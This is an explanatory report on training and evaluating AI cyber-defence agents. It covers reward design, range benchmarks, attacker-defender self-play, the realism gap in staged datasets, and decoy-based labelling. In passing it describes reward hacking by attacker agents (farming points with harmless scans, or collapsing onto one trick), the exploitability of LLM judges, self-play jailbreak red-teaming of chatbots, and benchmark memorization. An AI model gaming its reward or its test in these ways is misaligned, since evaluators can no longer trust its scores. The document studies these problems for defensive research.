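A shaped, or dense, reward gives points for many states and actions to guide the agent as it learns, while a sparse reward gives points only in a few states that correspond to the goal. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, compared the two by training 25 agents for each setting and testing each one in 1,000 exercises.

The scoring needed fixing first, because most simulators record no compromise if an attacker takes a machine and the defender restores it within the same time step. The ground truth score counts the largest number of machines compromised at any point in the step. The table gives the average of this score per step, so lower is better. The Yawning Titan column covers networks of 2 to 50 machines.

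| Reward in Yawning Titan | Yawning Titan score | Score with the CAGE 2 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| Sparse: +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Dense: −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested |
| Dense: the same, plus charges for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |
| Sparse: −1 only if all are compromised | 10.29 | 2.77 |

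The +1 works because every exercise begins with a clean network, so the agent earns it early and stops earning it as soon as the attacker gets in. The reward in the last row arrives only after a disaster, so a defender gets less feedback as it improves. Bates and colleagues also tried a version of the first reward that gave 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. It did about as well in most settings on a ten-machine network, so the positive sign doesn't explain the result.

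The standard CAGE 2 reward shows how reward shaping can mislead agents. It subtracts 0.1 per step for a compromised employee computer, 1 per step for a compromised enterprise server, and 1 for any restore. Restoring an employee computer therefore increases the total reward only if it keeps the machine clean for more than ten steps. Agents trained on this reward restored enterprise servers 57 times per 100-step exercise and employee computers only 16 times, although the attacker had to pass through the employee computers first. The attacker gained full control of an enterprise machine 21.8 times per exercise on average, compared with 1.3 times with the first sparse reward.

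But the sparse agents lost the critical service more often, 0.28 times per exercise compared with 0.03 for the shaped agents. A company that cares mainly about that service might prefer the shaped reward, and the shaped agents had the better average on CAGE 2's own scoring. The ground truth score also reflects a judgment about what matters, since it counts a clerk's laptop the same as the operational server.

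Bates and colleagues write that sparse rewards can lead agents to use costly actions sparingly. This held in CAGE 2, where agents trained on the first sparse reward made 66 restores per exercise and those trained on the standard reward made 86. But in Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, agents trained on the same sparse reward restored a machine at all 100 steps, while those trained on the reward that penalized actions did so at 81. The study's version of Yawning Titan contains only an attacker and a defender, so it doesn't model the work employees would lose during restores.

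Turn order also matters a great deal. With the sparse +1 reward, the average score was 0.90 compromised machines when the attacker always moved first and 6.91 when the order was random. Every other reward also did worse with random order. Real attackers don't take turns, and Hicks and colleagues recommend testing how much a trained agent depends on turn order. Their recommendation to use sparse rewards isn't independent support, because it rests partly on this line of work and the two papers share authors.

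Outside a simulator, nobody could have awarded the +1 at Calder in March, because nobody knew whether the network was clean.

### Ranges with real operating systems

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent real evidence instead of bits. The researchers studied alerts and weaknesses from 372 real compromised cloud hosts to choose typical scenarios. They then set up ten vulnerable Linux or Windows hosts, attacked each one themselves over a network, and saved a copy of its disk. In one scenario, the attacker guesses a password, installs a cryptocurrency miner, and hides several ways of restarting it after a reboot.

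The agent gets the disk copy, the security product's alerts, and the results of two automatic scans. It has to reconstruct the attack and write a plan for repairing the host. The attack is already over, so no attacker responds to the plan.

By design, only 30–40% of the attack's actions set off alerts, while the rest changed files or settings silently. Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints covering both kinds of action, so this answer key, unlike one made from detection rules, includes steps that set off no alerts. Each checkpoint gives up to 3 points for detection (finding the problem, supporting it with evidence and naming the right cause) and up to 2 for the repair plan. Three language models grade the reports against the checkpoints.

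Among 23 models, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for repair plans, although it refused one of the ten scenarios, which its average excludes. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. No model got everything right on any host. Repair plans often included a correct first step, such as deleting a malicious file, but left out replacing the stolen passwords. On average, the models scored 75.4% on detecting malicious files, processes and addresses but 58.8% on detecting the mechanisms that let an attacker keep access after a reboot, where a conventional scanner scored 2.1%.

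The three judges were also among the 23 contestants. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished near the bottom, which is some evidence against favoritism. A model's judgment would still be easier to exploit through reward hacking than a simulator's count. Every host in the set had been compromised, so the agent never has to decide whether there was an intrusion.

Ranges that test attackers often have no defender. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, acknowledged in a passage Saghir quotes that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds language models as live defenders to existing ranges, including commercial training labs and military ranges. Language-model attackers had succeeded 41–100% of the time when there were no defenders. Smaller models that a company can run on its own computers defended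 competently against leading models. Attackers used valid credentials every time they successfully moved to another machine, as the intruder did at Calder. The study pits existing models against each other and does not train them.

### How self-play produces an answer key

Self-play trains an attacker and a defender against each other. Suppose Calder builds a cyber range that copies its network. The attacking agent breaks in, and the range records every command with its machine and time. The defending agent sees only the telemetry and lists the machines it thinks the attacker controls. A program then checks that list against the range's record.

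If the attacker holds four machines and the defender names three of them plus an uncompromised print server, the defender has three hits, one miss and one false alarm. If each hit adds a point and each miss or false alarm subtracts one, its reward is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The defender loses the point for the missed machine immediately, without an analyst having to investigate. The range can also run exercises in which the attacker does nothing, so that it can score an all-clear.

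The simplest reward for the attacker is the defender's reward with the sign reversed, which makes the game zero-sum. But the attacker then gains a point from the false alarm on the print server, so it may learn to provoke false alarms instead of breaking in. Potteiger and colleagues avoid a similar problem by leaving the defender's penalty for restoring machines out of the attacker's reward.

Self-play also needs evenly matched agents, because if the defender always wins, every attempt gets the same reward and neither side learns. Shahid and colleagues simulated one computer with two small agents that are not language models. Within 200 exercises, the defender's total reward peaked near +60,000 while the attacker's fell to between −40,000 and −60,000. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker alone first to keep the defender from dominating later.

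That paper trains language models as both attacker and defender, but the target is a chatbot instead of a network. The attacker writes messages meant to make the defender produce something harmful. Most evidence on self-play with language models is of this kind. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model plays both roles. When only the attacker trained, its attacks converged on a few themes, such as asking for a disinformation campaign, but they stayed varied when both sides trained. After early runs with a single defender, *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker against a collection of different defenders, and reports that more defenders made the attacks more diverse.

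An attacker that settles on one successful trick is exploiting its reward, much like reward hacking, and the same could happen on a network. A defender trained only against that attacker would learn to spot only that trick. A chatbot's harmful answer can be read directly, but an intruder's traces are mixed with those of other users, so these results support the training method more than they predict what a network defender would learn.

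Partial rewards make reward hacking easier. Suppose an attacking agent earns 0.2 points for every valid command, to encourage it early in training, and 8 points for taking over a server, which it manages in one attempt out of five. Fifty harmless network scans earn 10 points, while a real attempt at the server earns 1.6 on average, plus whatever its commands earn. Training would favor scanning, and the labels used to score the defender would mostly be scans. A safer design rewards the attacker only the first time it reaches each stage of an attack.

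However, rewarding attackers only at the end can leave them too weak to test a defender well. Potteiger and colleagues trained attackers in CAGE 2 with extra powers, including a stealthy break-in that monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. Against the defender that won the original competition, an attacker trained on the standard reward disrupted the critical service for 24% of each exercise, while attackers rewarded for each stage of progress did so for 67% and 73%. Testing the defender against only a weak attacker would have greatly overstated its performance.

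### Which limits of self-play are serious

Saghir argues that self-play can't fully solve the problem of checking a defense, and he gives five reasons. The first and most serious is that the defender learns only the attacks its opponent can carry out. Potteiger and colleagues' experiment shows how much this limit matters. The two fixed attackers supplied with CAGE 2 never disrupted the critical service against the winning defender, but a learned attacker with exactly the same actions disrupted it for 66% of the exercise. A newer defender, KEEP, held out against that attacker but lost the service for 43% to 71% of the time once attackers had new actions.

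After further training against the learned attackers, KEEP cut their success rate to between 0% and 8%, and it did only slightly worse against the old ones. But these were the same attackers it had trained against, so a new one might find another way in. Someone also had to think of the stealthy break-in and program it before either side could learn about it. An attacker with a real command line has far more options than one in CAGE 2, but it still can't attack software the range doesn't contain.

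The second reason is that a range differs from a real network. This is just as serious for detection, but less so for deciding how to respond to a known intrusion. Scripted employees behave predictably, so a defender could learn to flag anything that isn't in the script, and the attacker would respond by imitating the script. Both agents would improve at a contest that has little to do with Calder, where the IT team uploads files in the middle of the night for its own reasons. How much performance drops outside the range has to be measured separately.

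Saghir's third point is that self-play replaces the question "is my defense complete?" with "is my attacker complete?" This is true, but it adds little to his first point and is an objection only to claims that a defense is complete. Saghir concludes that self-play measurably improves a defense without proving it complete.

His fourth is concept drift, which affects every detector. A range handles it better than most methods because an engineer can add the new software and train again. Saghir compares drift to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output, but the two seem to be different problems. Mode collapse can happen in a network that never changes, and training against several defenders may reduce it.

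The last problem is that somebody still has to design the reward. Saghir asks whether a defender should get credit for finding an attack after six months, and how to score a partial detection. The attacker's record doesn't settle either question. It can show that the intruder reached the backup server on day 10, but not how many false alarms are acceptable in exchange for detecting that. The Calder example shows that the choice of reward weights can decide the whole policy. This problem is more manageable than the first two because the choice is visible. A designer can train on several rewards and then, as Hicks and colleagues advise, look beyond the average score to check which machines the attacker reached and what the defender did about it.

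## How far simulated labels carry over to real networks

A defender trained in a cyber range or on generated logs gets labels that Calder's staff could not have supplied in March. How useful those labels are at Calder depends on the realism gap, which is how much performance drops, or a score loses its meaning, between staged data and real networks. A detector loses performance if it misses attacks at Calder that it would have caught in the range. Its score loses meaning if it works equally well in both places but the score no longer matches what the analysts see.

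The gap has five parts, and they need different remedies.

| Part | In staged data | At Calder | Can a developer correct the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack share | Perhaps 3% of records are malicious | Perhaps 0.001% | Yes, by arithmetic, if recall and the false positive rate stay the same |
| Background activity | Scripted users, or a few ordinary days | Monthly jobs, forgotten scripts, new software | No, but running the detector on Calder's logs gives a new false positive rate |
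| Attacker behavior | Techniques that somebody chose to stage | Whatever the intruder does | Partly, by weighting each technique by how common it is |
| What is logged | Every source the designers switched on | Fewer sources, kept for 90 days | Partly, by removing the missing sources and repeating the test |
| Label errors | Gaps and disputes in the answer key | Missed intrusions marked harmless | Only if the errors are random and their rate is known |

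Measuring the false positive rate on a real network takes almost no labeling, because attacks are rare. If a detector raises 6,000 alarms on a million of Calder's records and at most 10 of those records are malicious, at least 5,990 of the alarms are false. Before anyone relied on a test score, this check would catch models like Stamp's for malicious commands, which did well in testing and then flooded him with false alarms on live commands.

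Differences in attacker behavior are harder to correct for. Suppose a detector catches 90% of staged logins with stolen passwords and 30% of staged thefts with built-in tools. Its recall is 60% on an equal mix of the two. If four out of five real attacks are thefts with built-in tools, recall falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%. The developer has to estimate the real mix from intrusions that somebody found, and has no recall figure for techniques that nobody staged.

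Measured precision can be corrected for label errors only when the answer key omits attack records at random. If it omits a share m of them, the measured precision is the true precision times (1 − m). For example, if the key omits 20% of the attack records, a true precision of 50% is measured as 40%, and dividing by 0.8 recovers the true value. This correction fails for a key built from detection rules, because such a key doesn't omit records at random.

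### From 3% malicious records to 0.001%

HIDBench, which tests language models on system logs, includes a small log from a simulated company network. Of the log's 481 events, 16 (about 3%) are malicious. Sun and colleagues report rates for Claude Opus 4.6 on this log that correspond to ten alarms, seven of them correct. These counts give a precision of 70%, a recall of 44% (7 of 16 malicious events), and a false positive rate of 0.65% (3 of 465 benign events).

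If the same model, with the same 44% recall and 0.65% false positive rate, processes a million events of which 10 (0.001%) are malicious, it will catch about 4.4 of them and raise about 6,500 false alarms. Its precision is then about 0.07%, so about one alarm in 1,500 is real.

The same result follows from the precision alone, without the recall or the false positive rate:

new odds that an alarm is real = old odds × (new odds of an attack / old odds of an attack)

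The old odds that an alarm was real were 7 to 3, or 2.33. The odds that an event was malicious fell from 16 / 465 to 10 / 999,990. Multiplying 2.33 by the ratio of the new event odds to the old gives 0.00068, so the precision is again about 0.07%. A developer can correct any published precision this way if the publication also gives the attack share.

The correction can also change which model looks better. GPT-5.2 raised 23 alarms on the same log, 13 of them correct.

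| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 44% | 81% |
| False positive rate | 0.65% | 2.15% |
| Precision at 3% malicious | 70% | 57% |
| F1 at 3% malicious | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Precision at 0.001% malicious | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| F1 at 0.001% malicious | 0.0014 | 0.0008 |

The correction doesn't change which model has the higher precision, because it multiplies both models' odds by the same number. It does reverse their order by F1, which combines precision and recall. GPT-5.2 has the higher F1 when attacks are common, because its recall is better, and the lower F1 when they are rare, because it raises more false alarms.

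These corrected figures are also very imprecise, because the false positive rate rests on three false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's false positive rate runs from about 0.13% to 1.9%, which puts its corrected precision between roughly 0.02% and 0.3%. A model that raised no false alarms on this log would have a precision of 100% before and after the correction, even though its true false positive rate could be as high as 0.6%, since the log has only 465 harmless events. Showing that a false positive rate is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 harmless events without a single false alarm.

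### Two datasets that researchers learned to distrust

The arithmetic assumes that harmless activity on a real network resembles the harmless activity in the test. For the DARPA evaluations of 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory generated background traffic meant to resemble that of an Air Force base. John McHugh argued in a 2000 critique that the laboratory had not shown this resemblance. Nobody could therefore tell whether the detectors would raise as many false alarms on a real base as in the test.

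Abt and Baier, in *Are We Missing Labels?*, call both DARPA datasets heavily criticized and outdated. Neither contains the command-and-control traffic that modern malware uses to receive instructions, yet researchers used them heavily until about 2005. Abt and Baier also reviewed 106 network-security papers from 2009 to 2013. About 70% relied on data that the researchers had compiled themselves, and only 10% released their data. Researchers who build their own data avoid DARPA's flaws, but outsiders can't check the data for other flaws if it isn't released.

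CICIDS2017, a more modern public dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, contains five days of traffic from a staged network. Gints Engelen, Vera Rimmer and Wouter Joosen re-examined it in 2021 and found errors in how its creators had generated the traffic, grouped packets into connections and labeled them. They rebuilt or relabeled more than a fifth of the records, and classifiers did better on the corrected version.

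Other flaws in the data raised the classifiers' scores. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, cite a finding by Engelen's group that a classifier could reach high accuracy using only the destination port, because the staged attacks went to fixed ports. Since some flaws lowered scores and others raised them, no single factor can correct the many results published on the original data.

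### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A detector that has learned what attacks look like should also work on a second dataset. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) tested this on two staged datasets, one from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and one from the Canadian institute. Both describe network connections with the same measurements, such as bytes sent and duration. Atif and Ali drew equal numbers of harmless and malicious connections, then trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and RoBERTa, a small language model.

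| Trained on | Tested on | XGBoost F1 | RoBERTa F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW | UNSW | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Canadian | Canadian | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| UNSW | Canadian | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Canadian | UNSW | 0.07 | 0.06 |

RoBERTa scored 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 that a program would get on this balanced data by calling every connection an attack. RoBERTa flagged 78% of the harmless connections. XGBoost did better but still flagged 27% of them, which would mean about 275,000 false alarms per million connections if 0.001% were malicious.

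XGBoost's 0.81 on the Canadian data is itself optimistic, because Atif and Ali chose the model partly by its score on that data, which was supposed to test it. After they removed a measurement that revealed which machine had sent the traffic, the score was 0.05. Removing packet lengths as well lowered it to 0.03, and removing three more measurements raised it to 0.81. They kept that last version for the rest of the study. A developer who had only the UNSW data could not have made this choice, because the score on UNSW stayed at 0.997 throughout.

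Atif and Ali suggest that transfer worked in only one direction because most of the attacks in the Canadian data are floods of traffic and repeated password guesses. A model trained on them may learn that attacks are large, which wouldn't help it detect the quieter attacks in the UNSW data. They didn't check which kinds of attack each model missed, so this remains a hypothesis.

Hakim and colleagues ran a similar test on industrial devices such as sensors and controllers. They trained four very small models on one dataset, where all four scored an F1 of 0.97. F1 fell to 0.18–0.28 on a second dataset, where 10.6% of records were attacks, and to 0.09–0.13 on a third, where 7.3% were. Precision on the third was 5–7%, no better than flagging records at random. One model, a decision tree, flagged about 99% of the harmless records there.

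The four models depended heavily on port categories. The sign of an attack that the decision tree relied on most, a missing destination port, appeared in 40.5% of the attack records in its training data, but in 0.42% and 0.09% of those in the other two datasets. The dataset with the 7.3% attack share also lacked four of the models' input fields, so Hakim and colleagues filled them with zeros. This test therefore changed the background, the attacks and the logging at once, so it can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

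Labeled records from the new network helped some models. Training on 14,805 of them raised the decision tree's F1 from 0.17 to 0.64, but one neural network never improved. Calder has no such records, which is why it would want a detector trained elsewhere.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. A 2024 study by Cantone and colleagues, which both papers cite, found that near-perfect scores fell to chance level. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that the best model on each of two datasets did much worse when tested on the other, although the datasets shared only seven measurements, which gave the models less to work with.

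Researchers staged the attacks in all of these datasets. A drop in performance from one dataset to another shows that a detector learned patterns specific to the dataset it was trained on. Good performance on both would show only that the detector transfers between staged networks.

### HIDBench and the known time of the attack

Language models might avoid this problem, since they have general knowledge of attacks and need no training on the dataset. Sun and colleagues tested nine of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, on the DARPA exercises E3 and E5 and on the simulated company network. The model first picks out suspicious commands, and a program then adds the files, processes and connections linked to them. The model uses this material to write an account of the attack and list the suspicious items. By default, it does this three times, and a majority vote decides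 the result.

A full log is too long for a model to read, so Sun and colleagues used only the records from around the attack. They took the attack's start and end times from the official report and extended the range on each side by the length of the attack. If an attack ran from 14:00 to 16:00, the model would see the records from 12:00 to 18:00.

Nobody could cut such a window for Calder, because nobody knew there was an attack. A hunter would have to search all 124 six-hour windows in March, most of them with no trace of the intruder, and HIDBench doesn't measure how many false alarms a model raises on windows like those. Cutting the window also raises the proportion of attack records by discarding most of the harmless ones. The models were not told that the attack was in the middle of the window, so they could not use its position to find it.

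Even with this help, average precision fell from 83% in DARPA's E3 exercise to 15% in E5, based on the results that Sun and colleagues list for individual models. They report averages of 89% and 61%, but the 61% can't be right because none of the E5 results they list is above 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest E5 average, at 33%.

A lower attack share explains only part of the fall. On the THEIA computer, about 0.05% of the events shown to the models were malicious in both exercises, yet average precision fell from 78% to 7%. The average false positive rate across all three computers rose from 0.008% to 0.128%, a factor of 16. Sun and colleagues attribute this to noisier records and more ambiguous attacks in E5. Because the false positive rate changed even between two exercises in the same program, correcting the E3 results for E5's attack share would still have greatly overestimated performance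 in E5.

### The same attacks under seven logging conditions

HIDBench changes everything at once when it moves from one exercise to the other, whereas *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes only the logs. *APTInvestBench* reconstructs 56 attacks from public reports on advanced persistent threats, which are long, targeted intrusions, often by state-backed groups. Software based on EvidenceForge, the log generator from Cisco Talos, produced 16.4 million records, of which fewer than 0.07% belong to an attack. Each attack has up to seven versions of the logs.

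| Version of the logs | Share of attack actions that the records can still prove |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97.3% |
| Endpoint records only | 85.3% |
| Network records only | 37.3% |
| Only the most recent 4 to 8 hours, depending on the source | 65.3% |
| A random half of the network event groups | 94.7% |
| Evidence for one action deleted, as an intruder might | 85.3% |
| The same number of harmless records deleted | 97.3% |

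The shares come from the ten attacks, with 76 actions in total, that Wang and colleagues used for their main comparison. These shares set an upper limit on what any investigator could establish, and a developer can calculate that limit without running a model. The developer can then partly correct for the logging part of the realism gap by dividing the number of actions an agent proves by the number that the available logs can prove.

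The agent receives three leads, one from the attack and two from harmless activity. It searches the records and writes a report that must cite specific records for every step it claims. The score depends on whether the cited records are enough to prove those steps. For example, proving that the web server created a file may take one record showing that process 4120 created it and another showing that process 4120 was the web server. About 70% of the provable actions need at least two records. Because 63% can be proved by more than one combination, the scoring program accepts any sufficient combination.

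Wang and colleagues apply the same rules to the records the agent's searches returned and to those it cited. Across eleven models and all seven conditions, the searches returned sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the provable actions, but the reports cited it for only 25.0%. The newest models search much better than the average. With full logs, GPT-6 Astra's searches returned sufficient evidence for 80.3% of provable actions, compared with 16.4% from looking up only the three leads.

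Removing all the separate network records hardly changed the average coverage, but it often changed which actions the agents proved. On actions that both versions of the logs could prove, the reports covered 27.5% with full logs and 25.9% with endpoint records only. For every 1,000 chances to prove an action, the agents with endpoint records only lost 98 of the 275 they had proved with full logs, or 35.5%, and gained about 82 others.

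A team investigating a break-in can't trade one step for another in this way. If Calder's report added the search for user accounts on day 3 but left out the backup account's login on day 10, the average would stay the same, and nobody would know to change the backup password.

In 73% of the losses, the agent's searches never returned enough evidence. In the rest, the searches returned enough evidence but the report didn't cite it. In one case, both the full logs and the endpoint-only logs contained records proving that a web server had created a malicious file. The agent found these records in the full logs, but when it had only the endpoint records, it searched for the missing web-access logs and never retrieved the proof.

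Some of the 35.5% may be due to chance. Each logging condition was a separate run, and language-model agents rarely search the same way twice, so two runs on identical logs would probably also cover different actions. Comparing two runs on full logs would show how much of the turnover the missing records caused. If the turnover were mostly chance, the average would still hide it, but the cause would be the agents' inconsistency more than their dependence on particular logs.

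### Answer keys that anyone can read

The DARPA attack reports and many papers that discuss them are public, so a language model may have been trained on them. Sun and colleagues kept dataset names and labels out of their prompts, inspected the outputs for signs of memorization and found none. They also argue that the poor results on E5 show the models were reasoning rather than recalling the attacks.

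These precautions don't rule out memorization. The logs still contain distinctive names, such as vUgefal, a malicious file in E3 that the published reports name. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged it and explained that a randomly named program was running from a temporary folder. That is a good reason to flag the file, but a model that remembered the name could have given the same explanation. Memorization could also explain the fall from E3 to E5 if the models had read more about the older exercise.

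There is better evidence that E5 is harder, because the detectors Orthrus and Velox, which are not language models, also did worse on it. A more direct test for memorization would be to rename every file, process and address consistently throughout the log and run the models again. A large drop in performance would indicate memorization, much as asking the questions without the logs did for Boss of the SOC.

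APTInvestBench has a milder version of the problem. Its records are newly generated, so no model can have seen them, but a model may have read the public report an attack is based on and know what the attacking group usually does next. Human analysts use such knowledge too, but it would still make the agent look more capable than it would be against a group that nobody has written about.

Public data can also influence the people who design detectors. Arp and colleagues point out that once a dataset's characteristics are well known, researchers who develop methods on it draw on knowledge of the test data, even if no one trains on the test labels. They recommend adding experiments on more recent data. For the same reason, staged attacks used for reward can't also serve as an independent test.

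### What staged tests can support

The strongest argument for staged data is that, even if the scores don't carry over to real networks, the detector that does better in a staged test will usually do better on a real network too, and an attack missed in the test reveals a real weakness.

The evidence for the ranking claim is mixed. Velox had higher average precision than Orthrus on E3 (85% against 66%) but lower on E5 (12% against 43%). Among the four small models that Hakim and colleagues tested, the decision tree was the worst on one new network and the best on the other. When the nine language models in HIDBench are ranked by average precision on each exercise, the two rankings have a correlation of about zero (1 would mean identical orders), and GPT-4.1 goes from first to eighth. By the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure that also reflects recall, the correlation between rankings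 is about 0.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 comes first both times. A staged test may therefore identify a clearly better detector, but it is a weak guide to small differences.

A detector's misses in simulation carry over to real attacks better than its catches do. If an operator steals passwords from a Calder computer and the detector stays silent, it will probably also miss an intruder who does the same thing in the same way. Catching one version of an attack is poor evidence that the detector will catch the next, as Picus Labs' simulations of one password-stealing tool showed. Misses also carry over better from attacks on Calder's own computers than from generated logs, which may imitate the attack too poorly for the detector to recognize it.

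Confirming the ranking claim would take a comparison on working networks. Researchers could rank several detectors on staged data, stop changing them, and run them side by side at a group of companies for a year. They could rank the detectors by false alarms within weeks. Ranking them by recall would require unannounced red-team attacks that the developers had no part in choosing, random audits of records that no detector flagged, and any intrusions that outsiders reported. One company would have too few attacks for a reliable ranking. The Illinois center recorded three successful attacks in 578 days, and if one detector caught two of them and another caught one, a single different attack could reverse the order.

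Incident reports could test the claim about blind spots. If a product misses some techniques in a staged test and catches others, real intrusions that used the missed techniques should have gone unnoticed more often at companies running that product. Investigators would have to record which product was running and what it reported at each step of the intrusion. Such studies would also reduce reliance on laboratory results. Arp and colleagues found that more than half of the 30 papers they reviewed confined their evaluation wholly or partly to the laboratory.

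## Honeypots and decoys as sources of labels

Honeypots and decoys are systems, files or credentials with no legitimate use. They can label whatever a real intruder does on the real network, including techniques that staged attacks left out, as long as the intruder touches them. When the backup account logged in from the clerk's workstation at Calder on day 10, an administrator could have been testing a backup. A login with a decoy account, which belongs to no person or program, would have had almost no harmless explanation.

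A decoy's false positive rate starts close to zero because nobody's work involves the decoy. Epp lists fake credentials and tripwire files first among the checks defenders can build, and calls their signal binary. A decoy is either touched or not, but somebody still has to find out what caused the contact.

### Three places for a decoy

| Kind | Who can touch it | What a touch suggests |
|---|---|---|
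| Internet-facing honeypot | Anyone in the world | Someone is looking for weak machines, though perhaps not Calder's |
| Decoy host inside the network | Someone already inside, or an internal tool | A computer or account inside is exploring |
| Planted credential or file | Someone who has opened the place where it lies | Someone is reading, or using, what they found there |

Internet-facing honeypots produce the most data. Valeros and Garcia (2025), in *CTU Hornet 65 Niner*, recorded 12.4 million network connections at nine simple honeypots over 65 days, or about 21,000 per honeypot per day. The Kyoto-2006+ dataset covers ten years of traffic to 348 honeypots at Kyoto University. According to *AnoShift* (2022), a honeypot never requests a connection, so the dataset treats almost all incoming traffic as malicious, and 89.5% of its records count as anomalies.

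Most of this traffic is automatic scanning of the whole internet, which doesn't show whether anyone is inside Calder's network. Labels are not the bottleneck even for researchers who want to study attackers. hrbrmstr (2026), in *[un]prompted Spring 2026* describes a global network of such systems that had collected 22 terabytes of packet recordings and 32 terabytes of session data by February 2026, and attributes the difficulty of finding new attacks to the limit on how much one analyst can keep in mind.

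### Precision and coverage

If the decoys at a group of companies receive an average of one malicious touch and 0.1 harmless touches a month, labeling every touch malicious gives a precision of 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91%.

Precision still depends on the base rate of intrusions. If Calder had the same 0.1 harmless touches a month but only one intrusion a year, its decoys would receive one malicious touch and 1.2 harmless ones a year, for a precision of 45%. If only 30% of intruders touch a decoy, the malicious touches fall to 0.3 a year and precision to 20%. The decoys would still be useful, because Calder would have only three touches every two years and its analysts could investigate each one fully.

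The 30% coverage is the harder problem, because the other 70% of intrusions get no label from the decoys, and careful intruders are probably less likely to touch one. In the earlier example of 80 noisy and 20 quiet intrusions, if 35% of the noisy intruders and 10% of the quiet ones touch a decoy, the labels cover 28 noisy intrusions and 2 quiet ones. The quiet share then falls from 20% to 7%. But decoys may miss different intrusions from the ones that detectors miss, which would make the decoy labels a good second list for a capture-recapture estimate.

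A broken decoy also looks the same as one that nobody has touched. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is running a trial with 121 organizations and 14 suppliers of decoy products. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, the agency warns that badly configured tools may miss threats and create a false sense of security, and that results are hard to measure. Calder's staff can check that each decoy works by touching it once a month and confirming that the alert arrives.

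### Harmless touches

The 0.1 a month is what remains after filtering, and most filters have a cost.

| Harmless touch | Filter | What the filter can hide |
|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability scanner contacts every machine | Ignore its address during scheduled scans | An intruder who controls the scanner |
| A backup or search index reads every file | Ignore that program's account | An intruder who has stolen the account, as at Calder |
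| A media player or antivirus program opens the files in a folder | Move the decoy to a folder that programs don't read automatically | An intruder who looks only in the busier folder |
| A curious employee opens "Salaries 2026" | Ask the employee | An employee who is stealing data and lies about it |
| An administrator mistypes an address | Count only login attempts | An intruder who looks at the machine and leaves |

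A planted password avoids several of these problems if the alert fires when somebody uses the password, not when somebody reads the file. A backup program will copy a script containing a fake password every night, but it will never try to log in with the password. For decoy documents, Voris, Boggs and Stolfo propose writing them in a language that the company doesn't use and including tempting names. Employees can then see at once that the documents are fake and waste less time on them.

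The number of harmless touches also grows with the number of decoys. If Calder put a decoy file on each of its 1,000 computers and someone opened each file by accident once every three years, there would be about 28 harmless touches a month. Even with one malicious touch a month, precision would fall to about 3.5%.

### Tracing back from one touch

When an intruder touches a decoy, only that session is labeled as malicious. An analyst has to work from that session to find and label the intruder's earlier steps and any malicious activity on computers without decoys.

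Suppose Calder had planted a second script on the file server, next to the real one, containing the password of an invented account. On day 10 the intruder tries both passwords from the clerk's workstation, and the attempt with the invented account sets off an alert.

| Record to label | How the analyst reaches it |
|---|---|
| Day 10, attempt with the invented account | The alert itself |
| Day 10, backup account's login | Same workstation, minutes apart |
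| Day 9, opening of the scripts | The fake password was in only one file, and only the clerk's account had opened it |
| Day 3, foreign login at 02:14 | The clerk denies opening the file, so the analyst checks every login by her account |
| Day 3, listing of users and machines | It followed the foreign login, and she doesn't recognize the commands |
| Day 1, visit to the fake login page | The clerk remembers the email |

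The evidence gets weaker toward the bottom of the table, where it depends on somebody's memory. The analyst also can't label all activity on the workstation malicious, because the clerk was working on it the whole time. If the intruder had reached a fifth computer without leaving a trace in these logs, the search would have missed it.

An early catch also cuts the record short. Calder would lock the intruder out on day 10, preventing the theft on day 17. This leaves a training set with plenty of examples of intruders looking around and few of intruders stealing data. A defender who wants labels for the later steps has to let the attacker continue somewhere harmless.

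### Red teamers against decoys

The largest controlled test is *The Tularosa Study* (2019), in which more than 130 professional red teamers attacked a simulated network. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analyzed a full day's work by 123 of them. Every participant's network had 50 real computers. For 60 participants, the researchers added 50 decoys that answered scans almost exactly as real machines did but resisted every exploit. They told half of these 60 that there might be deception on the network.

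| | Told nothing (30 people) | Told of possible deception (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine | 30 | 30 |
| Tried to log in to a decoy | 22 | 11 |
| Average time to the first decoy alert | 21 minutes | 12 minutes |

The first row is the best evidence that decoys can catch attackers early. Counting only login attempts removes most harmless touches, but in the second row it would also have reduced the number of attackers caught from 60 to 33.

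Coverage would be lower at Calder than on the simulated network. Half the machines on that network were decoys, and the instructions asked participants to learn as much as they could about it in a day, with no defenders working against them. Calder's intruder connected to only three machines besides the clerk's. An intruder who picked three machines at random would have an 88% chance of hitting a decoy if half the machines were decoys, but only a 3% chance if ten in 1,000 were. Real intruders don't pick at random, so where the decoys are matters more than how many there are.

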